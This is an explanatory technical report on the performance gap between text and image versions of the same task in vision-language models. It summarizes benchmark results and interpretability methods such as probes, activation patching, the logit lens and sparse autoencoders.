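# Why Vision-Language Models Answer Differently When the Same Task Is an Image Instead of Text

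## How a vision-language model takes in pixels and text

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. People give these models photographs, screenshots, charts and scanned pages, usually with a typed question. They can therefore present the same question as text or as an image, and the choice often changes the answer.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested this with five tasks, including counting. In the text version of the counting task, the model received a list of seven nouns, such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree", and had to say how often one of them occurred. In the image version, it received a picture of objects and had to count one kind, such as bananas. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, got 89.3 percent of the lists and 73.4 percent of the pictures right. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-VL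 got 79.3 percent of the lists and 70.9 percent of the pictures right. Mistral's Pixtral-12B counted better in pictures (66.1 percent) than in lists (49.3 percent), although it did better with text on three of the other four tasks.

A matched pair is two versions of a task with the same content, one given as text and the other as an image. Different answers to a matched pair are puzzling because the same weights produce both, the question is worded almost identically, and once the model has recognized the bananas, counting them should be the same task. Following each version through the model helps show where the processing could differ.

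### From words and patches to one sequence

The word list reaches the model's first layer in fewer steps than the image. A tokenizer cuts the list into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in an embedding table, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, and retrieves a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. The token for "tree" has the same vector wherever it appears in the list. So whoever wrote the list has already divided the scene into objects and named them before the first layer runs.

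Images, unlike text, have no fixed vocabulary. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA 1.5, a small open model that interpretability researchers often study, processes an image. The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. An image encoder then turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Each patch's vector can include information from every other patch. An adapter, which is a linear map or a small network, converts each vector to the language model's input width, producing the visual tokens.

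Many models also compress the image before passing it to the language model. Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers 56 by 56 pixels, so two small objects may share one token, while a large object may spread over dozens.

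The model then places the visual tokens and the embedded text in a single sequence, in LLaVA's case with the image first. From here on one stack of layers, the decoder, handles both kinds of vector with the same weights. At every position the decoder keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds two terms to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention sublayer and f(l) is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer.

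Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query at the current position, compares it with the key at each available position, and averages the values stored there, weighted by how well each key matches the query. A mask hides later positions, so in LLaVA, where the image comes before the question, the visual tokens pass through every layer without information from the question. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, which are its neurons, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

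After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A high logit for "3" makes "3" the likely answer. To produce that high logit, attention has to carry information about the bananas from the image positions to the final position by the end of the last layer.

### Adapter, native and cross-attention models

An adapter model joins an image encoder to a language model already trained on text. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme example in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They froze an image encoder of about 400 million parameters and GLM-5.2, a text-only model of 743 billion, and trained only a 50-million-parameter adapter between them. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with figures, the combined model scored 56.8 percent with the images and 42.3 percent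 without them, so GLM-5.2 could use images even though its own weights had never been trained on any.

Most adapter models go through much more training than that. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL's adapter alone on 67 billion tokens and then the whole model on roughly two trillion more (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen3-VL also departs from the simple route above by adding features from three levels of the image encoder directly to the residual stream in the first three decoder layers. Two adapter models can thus differ greatly in how far the language model has adjusted to images, so a result on LLaVA may not hold for Qwen3-VL.

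A natively multimodal model trains on images and text together from the start. In the usual method, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes it, a single decoder learns to predict the next token in sequences that mix text and images, and only its predictions of text tokens count toward the training loss. This loss trains the model to make visual tokens useful for predicting words, but doesn't directly require them to resemble the vectors for words.

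A "native" vision-language model can still have an image encoder. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) gave all their models the same kind of pretrained encoder and varied only when images entered training. With a fixed amount of data, mixing images in from the first step better preserved performance on text, while adding them later led to better performance on images, an advantage that shrank as models grew. They also estimated that, for a 300-million-parameter model learning to predict image captions, a token of ordinary text helps about 1 percent as much as a caption token. Some models have no separate encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares an encoder-free 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 with a larger version that has an encoder.

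Cross-attention models keep the image out of the text sequence. Extra attention layers let text positions draw information from image vectors and add it to their own residual stream. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the image vectors in the basic design do not change from layer to layer, whereas inserted visual tokens go through the same updates as words. Researchers therefore cannot use a basic cross-attention model to study at which decoder layer a visual token becomes more word-like. *CASA* also found cross-attention only a few percent behind insertion on most benchmarks under identical training, but insertion is now the dominant design, and nearly all the evidence about model internals comes from it.

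Papers' labels for these models are unreliable. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, class Gemma 3 as native. Nikankin and colleagues class it as an adapter model, though they mention in the same passage that its decoder trained on visual prompts from scratch. "Native" here describes how the model was trained, while "adapter" describes how its components are connected. The training criterion is more useful for asking what a decoder has learned about images, and by that criterion Gemma 3 is native. The term "early fusion" is even less reliable. Liew and colleagues use it for native training, while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses it for LLaVA.

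### What counts as the same task

Researchers build matched pairs in three ways, and each keeps different things constant.

One way is to render text as an image. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, printed exam questions in black on a white background and gave each one to the model as text, as an image, and as a mixture of the two. They also had the model transcribe the image, and kept for their main comparison only the questions whose letters and digits it transcribed perfectly. This ensures that the words are identical and that the model can read them, but typography and the number of tokens still differ. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found that the choice of font alone could change accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, with a handwriting font lowering it the most. They also found that images of real documents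 (pages from scientific PDFs and screenshots of Wikipedia) often gave smaller gaps than synthetic renderings. Van Sprang and colleagues had found an effect of colour and resolution but none of font. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their own use of accuracy as the measure, instead of agreement between answers. The transcription filter probably contributes too, since it removes the cases in which a font makes the text unreadable.

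Another way is to pair a scene with a description, as in the banana example. Nikankin and colleagues also used computer-generated scenes of four coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them, such as the third from the left. The text version lists the colours in order. Both versions contain enough information to answer the question, but the text gives only the relevant facts, already in order, while the picture also shows shapes, sizes and shadows, and the model has to work out the order from the objects' positions. The text can also be incomplete. In a task about whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral, the captions stop after 20 tokens, some mid-sentence.

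The third kind of pair names an entity in the text version and shows it in the image version. The text prompt names the basketball player Dennis Rodman and asks which sport he plays, while the image prompt shows his photograph and asks the same question. The two versions share only the fact being asked for. The photograph does not contain his name, so the model has to recognise him before it can recall anything about him. Nikankin and colleagues removed photographs that contained clues to the answer, such as a basketball. Venhoff and colleagues first asked the model to identify the entity and discarded the cases it got wrong. This rules out failures of recognition, but the model still has to perform the extra step of recognition. For adapter models, they also took the text answers from the original language model, before any training on images, so the text and image conditions differ in weights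 as well as in input.

Pictures of objects and pictures of written words test different things, as an experiment in *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows. They replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the things named, such as playing cards or a gas tank, and, as a control, with pictures of the written words. In seven of nine models, 72 to 95 percent of the lost accuracy appeared only with pictures of things. In the other two, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OV-7B, over 90 percent of the loss already appeared with pictures of words. A performance gap can therefore come mostly from difficulty recognising objects in one model and mostly from difficulty reading in another. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a word and a picture are never fully equivalent, because a word is general and a picture shows one particular instance. Two annotators, choosing among four options, matched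 92 and 89 percent of the pictures to the intended concept.

### Performance gap and representation gap

Hua and colleagues call the drop in accuracy from text to image the "modality gap". Earlier work on CLIP and similar models used the same phrase for the separation between image vectors and text vectors, which occupy different regions of the models' shared space. To distinguish the two, this report calls the separation between vectors the "representation gap". The "performance gap" is accuracy (or some other measure of behaviour) on the text version minus the same measure on the image version.

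Lee and colleagues measured the second kind in their GLM-5.2 system. They averaged all image-token vectors, averaged all text-token vectors, and took the cosine between the two averages, which is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine was 0.02 before the first layer, 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. The same system gained 14.5 points on MMMU-Pro from seeing the images, so a wide representation gap at the input does not in itself prevent a model from using a picture. A cosine near 1 also does not guarantee that the model will use the picture well, because the two averages can be similar even when the image vectors for bananas are far from the text vectors for "banana".

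### Probes, patching and directions

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain some piece of information. Suppose a researcher records the residual stream h at layer 10 for a thousand pictures, half of them with bananas. She fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the banana pictures and negative for the rest. If the rule also sorts new pictures correctly, the layer 10 activations contain the information in a form that lets a flat boundary separate the two groups. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell object patches from background patches. On the adapter's output, before any decoder layer, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 78 decoder layers together raised the score by at most 0.03.

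A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because the probe is a separate classifier fitted afterwards to the model's activations. For example, activations on the banana pictures may also encode the colour of the tablecloth, and a probe would find it even if the colour had no effect on the model's count. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be encoded in a form that no linear boundary can separate.

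Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model affect its answer. They run the model on two inputs with different answers, such as a picture of three bananas and a picture of five, and save the activations from the second run. They then repeat the first run with one activation, such as the output of one attention head, replaced by its saved counterpart. If the logit for "5" rises relative to the logit for "3", that head's output affects the count. Testing every component this way takes many runs, so Nikankin and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching. Patching results can be misleading if the two pictures differ in more than the number of bananas, because the patch carries over the other differences too. Mixing two runs may also put the model in a state that no real input would produce.

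Researchers can use a difference-of-means direction both to read a model's activations and to change them. To get a direction for happy versus sad scenes, they subtract the average activation on sad scenes from the average on happy scenes. In a toy model with two-dimensional activations, averages of (4, 1) for happy scenes and (0, 1) for sad ones give the direction (4, 0). A new scene with activation (3, 6) lies 3 units along it, closer to the happy average than to the sad one. This reading has the same limits as a probe. If the happy pictures are also brighter, the direction will partly track brightness. Researchers can also remove the component along the direction, which turns (3, 6) into (0, 6), or add more of it, and see whether the model's answer changes. They compute a refusal direction the same way, using refused and accepted requests instead of happy and sad scenes. They can also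 compute a direction from text alone and apply it to activations on images, but this works only to the extent that the model represents the distinction the same way for both.

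## How large the gap is once reading errors are set aside

Most models read printed questions well but still answer some of them differently than they answer the same questions as text, so misreading doesn't fully explain the performance gap. Researchers have tested for misreading by having models transcribe the images and comparing the transcripts with the answers. The gap that remains ranges from zero to more than 60 points, and much of that variation comes from the task, the prompt and how the image looks.

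### Agreement between text, image and mixed questions

Van Sprang and colleagues built their benchmark, REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), from three existing question sets and one new one. The existing sets are MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), ARC (grade-school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). They left out questions longer than 800 characters, and also those with LaTeX code, because a formula can have several correct transcriptions. They tested fifteen models on every question as text, as an image and in the mixed form, always prompting for step-by-step reasoning.

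Their main measure is the render-equivalence rate, the share of all questions to which the model gives the same answer in all three forms. The cross-modality failure rate covers only questions that the model gets right in at least one form, and is the share of those that it gets wrong in at least one other. Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions as follows:

| Question | Text | Mixed | Image |
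|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right |
| 6 | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 9 | wrong (B) | wrong (B) | wrong (B) |
| 10 | wrong (A) | wrong (C) | wrong (D) |

The model gives the same answer in all three forms to questions 1 to 5 and question 9, so its render-equivalence rate is 60 percent (6/10). It gets questions 1 to 8 right in at least one form but gets 6, 7 and 8 wrong in another, so its cross-modality failure rate is 37.5 percent (3/8). Its accuracy is 70 percent on text and 60 percent on images. The performance gap is only 10 points, although switching from text to image turned a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right, on three of the ten questions.

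On the questions that each model had transcribed perfectly, the render-equivalence rate ranged from 6.6 percent for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7 percent for GPT-5-mini. The largest change from including the misread questions was 1.6 points, for Gemma-3-4B, which had transcribed only 83.5 percent of the questions perfectly. Of the questions GPT-5-mini could solve in at least one form, it still failed 8.7 percent in another. A few of those failures may be random, because GPT-5-mini has no setting that makes its output deterministic.

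The lowest render-equivalence rates overstate the gap. Wrong answers to open-ended problems seldom match, so a model that can't solve the problems gets a low rate even if their form makes no difference. Gemini-2.5 Flash Lite gave matching answers across forms on 87.6 percent of the ARC questions but only 13.3 percent of the new, harder problems, and its average over the four sets, 54.3 percent, is far from both. The cross-modality failure rate avoids this by counting only problems the model solves in at least one form. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, it was still 82.3 percent. On GSM-Symbolic, Phi-4 solved 85.9 percent of the problems in at least one form, but only 36.7 percent in all three.

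Memorisation could also produce a gap. MMLU and ARC have been public for years, and a model that saw the questions as text during training might recall the answers only when it sees that text again. Van Sprang and colleagues therefore generated 150 new puzzles, whose answers the models could not have memorised. Each puzzle gives three to five equations in letters that stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9, such as 2A + B = 15, and asks for the value of another expression, such as 3B − A + 2C. Most of the models transcribed every puzzle without error. Gemma-3-12B solved 84.0 percent of the puzzles as text and 76.0 percent as images, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 87.2 and 75.2 percent.

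Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models inherently do better with text. Their results on exam questions support this more than their results on puzzles do. Six of the fifteen models solved more puzzles as images than as text, including InternVL3-2B (33.3 percent against 14.0) and Gemini-2.5 Flash Lite (49.3 against 42.7). One puzzle is worth 0.7 points, so several of the differences, in both directions, amount to only one or two puzzles. Phi-4 scored 22 points higher with text than with images on GSM-Symbolic but 4 points lower with text on the puzzles, so familiarity with the older questions may still account for some of the text advantage on GSM-Symbolic. InternVL3-14B also did better with images on some of the exam questions, scoring 94.2 percent against 92.9 with text on ARC and 93.0 against 91.2 on GSM-Symbolic.

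### Large drops on arithmetic, mostly small ones on knowledge

Sun and colleagues measured accuracy instead of agreement, testing seven models with five kinds of input. In the first three, each model received everything as text, everything as an image, or the content as an image with a typed instruction. The fourth was a one-pass test, in which the model had to transcribe the image and then solve the problem in the same response. The fifth was a two-pass test, in which the model only transcribed the image, and the researchers then gave it the transcript as a text question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and on MMLU.

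| Model | GSM8K, text | GSM8K, image | GSM8K, two-pass | MMLU, text | MMLU, image | MMLU, two-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 | 92.3 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 | 59.8 | 33.9 | 71.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 64.0 | 62.3 | 80.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 | 37.9 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
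| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 73.6 |

On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when the problem became an image and InternVL3-8B lost 35, while the other five models lost almost nothing or gained. On MMLU, InternVL3-8B lost 26 points and no other model lost as many as 8. When Sun and colleagues typed the instruction and left only the question in the image, InternVL3-8B scored 69.1 on MMLU, higher than its score with text alone.

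Some of these scores depend more on the prompt than on the form of the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 19.5 percent of GSM8K right as text, yet in REST it solved 84.4 percent of the GSM-Symbolic problems as text and 82.1 percent as images. GSM-Symbolic consists of variants of GSM8K problems, so difficulty can hardly explain a difference of 65 points. The REST prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, whereas Sun and colleagues' prompts asked for the final answer between two markers and didn't mention reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was given GSM8K problems as images in two conditions, and it solved 94.9 percent when the instruction was also in the image but 4.5 percent when the instruction was typed. Sun and colleagues think that most of the gap arises because models reason less when a question is an image, and the comparison with REST at least shows how much arithmetic scores can depend on reasoning.

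### How much misreading can explain

The two-pass test separates reading from solving. Qwen3-VL-8B gives the clearest result. It solved 30.7 percent of the GSM8K problems as images and 94.8 percent from its own transcripts, slightly more than from the original text. The model could read and solve the problems in separate steps, but mostly failed when it had to do both directly from the image.

For other models the test is harder to interpret. Pixtral-12B scored 3.8 percent on the original text but 55.1 percent on its own transcripts. A transcript can't contain more information than the original, so the wording or layout of the second prompt must have made the difference. On GSM8K, GPT-5.2 fell from 96.5 percent on images to 68.2 percent on its transcripts. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, three models scored zero in the two-pass test, and Sun and colleagues suspect that transcription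 removed the indentation that code depends on.

Asking for a transcript and a solution in a single response often failed altogether. InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B scored zero on ARC, where guessing would give about 25 percent, so they probably didn't answer in the required format. Van Sprang and colleagues also told models to transcribe first and then solve, with mixed results. Accuracy rose 10 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the equation puzzles and fell 13 points for DeepSeek-VL2-Small on MMLU.

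Sun and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.238 between word error rate in transcription and image accuracy, across pairs of a model and a dataset. Accuracy tended to be lower when more words were misread, but word error rate accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in accuracy (0.238 squared). This figure probably understates the harm that misreading can do, because word error rate counts a misread name in an arithmetic problem the same as a "12" misread as "72", though only the second error affects the answer.

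Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, divided the gap into two parts. They tested four open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with the original text, an image of it, and the model's own transcript of that image. The gap is then

text − image = (text − transcript) + (transcript − image)

where each term is an accuracy. The first bracket is the loss from reading, and the second is the loss that remains when the model has to work from the image instead of its own transcript. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures are 4.66 = −0.87 + 5.53. Three of the four models did slightly better with their transcripts than with the original text, and the fourth lost only 0.3 points. By this measure reading errors cost them almost nothing, while working from the image cost between 5.5 and 13 points.

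Lau and colleagues also report that 92 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to images came on problems it had transcribed correctly. This is weaker evidence against misreading as the main cause than it sounds. The model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, so nearly all its wrong answers would fall among those even if misreading were very harmful. It would also have got many of the same problems wrong as text. Failure rates are a better comparison. The model failed 11 of the 16 misread problems (69 percent) and 133 of the other 484 (27 percent). If it had failed the misread problems at the lower rate, it would have gained six or seven right answers, or about 1.3 points. Misreading therefore does hurt accuracy, but it is too rare to explain most of the gap, which is nearly 5 points.

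Putting the question in the picture causes larger losses. In *When Prompts Become Pixels*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used benchmarks that already include an image, such as a chart or a geometric diagram. They printed the question in a white panel above the image and replaced the typed question with "Help me solve the problem". Accuracy fell for all six models on all four benchmarks, by 17.8 points on average. For their main model, adding an empty panel while leaving the question typed changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and giving the question both in the panel and as typed text changed it by at most 0.6. The extra panel and the resizing of the picture therefore can't explain the drop.

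In a further test on two tasks, the model transcribed 87.6 percent of the printed questions exactly but answered only 48.4 percent correctly. This difference alone is weak evidence of a format gap, since many of the questions are hard in any form. But when Wang and colleagues kept the image and added the model's own transcript to the prompt, accuracy rose by 7.7 points, so the model made better use of the same words as text.

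### Fonts, resolution and real pages

Each measurement of the gap uses text printed in one particular way. Van Sprang and colleagues used DejaVu Sans at 200 dots per inch (DPI), and Sun and colleagues used a fixed canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of matched text and image questions, uses 16-point Arial on images 800 pixels wide. If such choices change accuracy, scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

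REST+, an extension of REST, tests this with 1,085 MMLU questions. Each question appears as text and as ten images: three fonts at three resolutions, plus one version in coloured letters. A model counts as consistent on a question only if all eleven answers agree, which almost guarantees lower scores than in REST. InternVL3-14B scored highest, at 72.1 percent.

Sun and colleagues found a 47-point swing between fonts, but van Sprang and colleagues found nothing similar in REST+. For most models, accuracy in REST+ varied by less than 2 points between fonts, so the studies' results can't differ mainly because Sun and colleagues measured accuracy instead of agreement. Most models also did about equally well in every font when misread questions were included, so excluding those questions doesn't explain much either. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 76.3 percent in Courier New and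 82.7 percent in DejaVu Sans, a difference that nearly disappeared on the questions it had transcribed correctly.

The choice of fonts is a more likely reason. Sun and colleagues' handwriting font, Priestacy, caused the large losses, while their monospaced font and inverted colours did little harm. The REST+ fonts were DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font that van Sprang and colleagues had checked for legibility at the lowest resolution. REST+ also uses only MMLU questions, each with a request for step-by-step reasoning, whereas Sun and colleagues' comparison covers several datasets, some with much less stable scores. Printing the REST+ questions in Priestacy would show how much of the disagreement comes from the font alone.

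Low resolution mostly harms reading. At 50 DPI, Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed only 57 percent of the REST+ images perfectly, against 94 percent at 200 DPI, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 73.4 percent. On the images it had read perfectly, accuracy fell only from 83.6 to 82.1 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell further on images it could read, from 71.9 to 67.3 percent. These comparisons are rough because a model can read different questions at different resolutions, and those it can still read at 50 DPI may be easier. Gemma-3-12B seems to improve at 50 DPI when misread questions are left out (76.1 percent against 71.4), but its two scores are nearly equal when all questions are included. Sun and colleagues found that most models tolerated half the original resolution on ARC but got sharply worse below that.

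The evidence on colour is weaker than van Sprang and colleagues suggest. Every model did better with at least one of six colours than with black, but each colour was tested on a different set of only about 180 questions. At 80 percent accuracy, a score on 180 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best of six colours would usually beat black by chance. Most models did better in red, but they all saw the same questions in red, and those questions may have been easier.

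*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) compares how models use a passage of evidence given as text or as an image. Transcripts of the images were nearly perfect, yet the models used the two forms differently. Changing the look of the whole passage had minor effects, while highlighting the words that contained the answer had much larger ones.

The gap reversed on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, when Sun and colleagues used real documents. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.8 percent with images of the PDF pages and 53.3 percent with the text. They attribute this to the many documents in the models' training data, which look more like real pages than like artificial renderings.

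Their own results mostly count against that explanation. On the full set of QASPER questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 35.6 percent with text, 65.8 percent with real pages and 65.6 percent with plain renderings of the text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 43.2, 75.1 and 74.4 percent. Plain renderings gave nearly the whole gain, so the familiar look of real pages can't explain it. Something in the text condition, perhaps the length of a whole paper as a prompt, probably held the text scores down. Sun and colleagues also say they removed questions that depend on figures or tables, but the scores in their main comparison match those their appendix lists for exactly that kind of question. If the appendix is right, the page images contained information that the text lacked.

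On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, models usually scored lower with real screenshots than with text. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 95.0 to 85.5 percent and GPT-5.2 from 97.5 to 71.7, though Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 80.0 to 83.5. The test has only 100 questions, and the screenshots don't exactly match the text passages. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the screenshot shows a differently worded version of the article and includes text missing from the passage.

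### Pictures of things instead of words

Models lose more accuracy when pictures replace some of a question's words than when the question is printed as an image. Hua and colleagues tested 42 models on 1,516 MMLU questions in which pictures replaced an average of four or five words or phrases. Every model scored lower than it did on text. Losses ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B and averaged 19.6. In REST, 12 of the 15 models lost less than 8 points on MMLU questions printed as images. GPT-4o-mini lost 7.4 points in REST and 28.8 with Hua and colleagues' pictures, although the two studies also used different prompts.

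Each picture also adds many visual tokens, which makes the input longer. To test whether the added length caused the gap, Hua and colleagues changed the pictures back to words and put blank white images of the same size before the question. Accuracy stayed within 1 point of the text score in all nine models tested. In their control with pictures of written words, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.6 percent, compared with 98.4 percent with text and 92.6 percent with pictures of things.

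The average gap of 19.6 points applies to questions chosen to depend on the replaced words. Hua and colleagues kept a question only if Gemini-2.0-Flash answered it correctly as text, failed it with those words removed, and answered it correctly again with captions in place of the pictures. A random sample of MMLU would probably show a smaller gap. When GPT-5-mini did most of the filtering instead, nine models kept the same ranking, but Gemini-3-Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points. Accuracy was also 4.6 points lower with pictures found in a web collection than with generated ones, which tend to show the object with less clutter.

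In chess, too, the gap depends on the kind of picture. Van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether the white bishop could capture a black pawn in one move. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4 percent correctly from text, 94.0 percent from a drawn diagram and 61.5 percent from a photograph of the board. InternVL3-14B, which did as well with printed exam questions as with typed ones, scored 75.8 percent from text and 60.1 percent from the diagram. A model that does well on printed text may therefore not do well on other images. Similarly, Hua and colleagues compared their gaps with those from SEAM, a benchmark of matched pairs in chess, chemistry, music and graph theory, and found almost no correlation across eight models (−0.03).

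Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, had an average gap of 10.1 points in Hua and colleagues' test, compared with 25.5 for the other models. The two groups differ in age and size, so comparisons within a family are more informative. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-4B had a gap of 10.9 points, and the ordinary version had a gap of 18.4. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. It widened the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about as much for the 8B version.

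Wang and colleagues found the opposite with printed questions. On MATH-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with figures, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-4B lost 27.4 points when the question moved into the image, while the ordinary version lost 16.8. Wang and colleagues put the whole question into the image, whereas Hua and colleagues left the question and instructions mostly as text and turned some of the objects into pictures. Training in reasoning may help a model work out what a picture shows without helping it treat printed words as the task.

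Hua and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-7B on the same instructions either as text or with some words replaced by pictures. The gap was 23.2 points before this training. It widened to 26.8 after training on text and narrowed to 16.7 after training with pictures. In a second version of the experiment, training with pictures of printed words raised the model's accuracy at reading words from 90.0 to 92.7 percent, but its accuracy on questions with pictures of things barely changed, going from 44.7 to 43.9 percent. Reading words and recognising objects seem to be partly separate problems, at least in this model.

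### From IsoBench to the newest models

The gap appeared soon after vision-language models became widely available. *IsoBench* (2024) presented the same problems as images, as LaTeX and as code. Claude 3 correctly identified whether a mathematical function was even, odd or neither 43.2 percent of the time from an image, 73.7 percent from LaTeX and 77.6 percent from code, where guessing would give 33.3 percent. Images sometimes produced better results, as when GPT-4 Turbo classified functions as convex or concave with 74.8 percent accuracy from images and 65.6 percent from LaTeX. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) later tested models on the same benchmark and reports that adding the image to the text helped little or not at all, and in some cases slightly hurt performance.

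More capable models have smaller gaps, but size alone helps little. Among the open models Hua and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller. In REST, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was no more consistent than the 32-billion-parameter version (83.7 versus 84.7 percent).

Lau and colleagues tested three of the newest models on images of printed questions from MATH-500 and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

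| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |

The average loss was 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on GPQA Diamond. The MATH-500 loss looks small partly because the text scores are close to 100, but Gemma4-31B's error rate nearly doubled, from 3.3 to 6.0 percent. Misreading may account for some of the loss on GPQA Diamond, where a wrong subscript in a chemical formula can change the answer. A two-pass test on these models would show how much of the loss comes from misreading.

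## What image content looks like inside the language model

Models often transcribe a printed question correctly and then answer it wrongly, so the words must be recoverable from the visual tokens. It is less clear what form the words take inside the decoder and at which layer they start to resemble text. Some researchers find that visual tokens become word-like only in the later layers, which would leave few layers to reason with them. Others find that they resemble text before the first layer. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups compared visual tokens with different things.

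### Reading with the output vocabulary

The logit lens compares a visual token with the words the model can output. Researchers apply the unembedding matrix, which normally produces the logits after the last layer, to a vector from any layer and position. They read the highest-scoring word as a description of what the vector encodes.

Neo and colleagues applied it to LLaVA 1.5 with 170 photographs, each containing a large labelled object, and checked whether the visual tokens covering the object decoded to its name. In the best layer for each photograph (on average, layer 25.7 of 33), 23.7 percent of these tokens did. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5 percent, and the best layer was on average layer 25.1 of 29. Some readings were more specific than the label, such as "diam" (the start of "diamond") on a patterned sweater.

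A visual token can be read as a description of its image patch only if information about an object stays in the tokens where the object appears. Neo and colleagues tested this by replacing the visual tokens on and next to a small object, about 33 tokens, with an average visual token. LLaVA then stopped naming the object in 72 percent of the cases where it had named it before. Replacing 40 random tokens made it stop in only 2 percent of cases.

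However, the logit lens favours late layers. The model learned its unembedding matrix for last-layer vectors, so a vector from layer 3 may encode an object clearly in a form that the matrix can't decode. The matrix also scores candidates for the next word, which may not describe the patch. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the logit lens returned "potato" for a patch showing the printed word "couch".

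### Reading with features learned from text

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The vectors d are called features, b is a constant vector, and nearly all the weights z are zero for any given activation. Researchers train the autoencoder on text activations from one layer, then describe each feature by the texts that activate it. For example, mentions of fruit might activate one feature. If the autoencoder can rebuild a visual token from a few features, and those features match what the image shows, then the token is made of the same features as text at that layer.

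Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected a CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2b and trained only a linear adapter between them, so the language model's features stayed unchanged. They used existing autoencoders for every layer of Gemma to reconstruct the visual tokens. On 5,000 examples, they measured how far the reconstructions were from the originals and what share of the features was active. On another 1,000, they took the three strongest features in each image, excluding those that are active very often, and had GPT-4o judge whether any of the features' descriptions matched the image. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with language features in the earlier layers.

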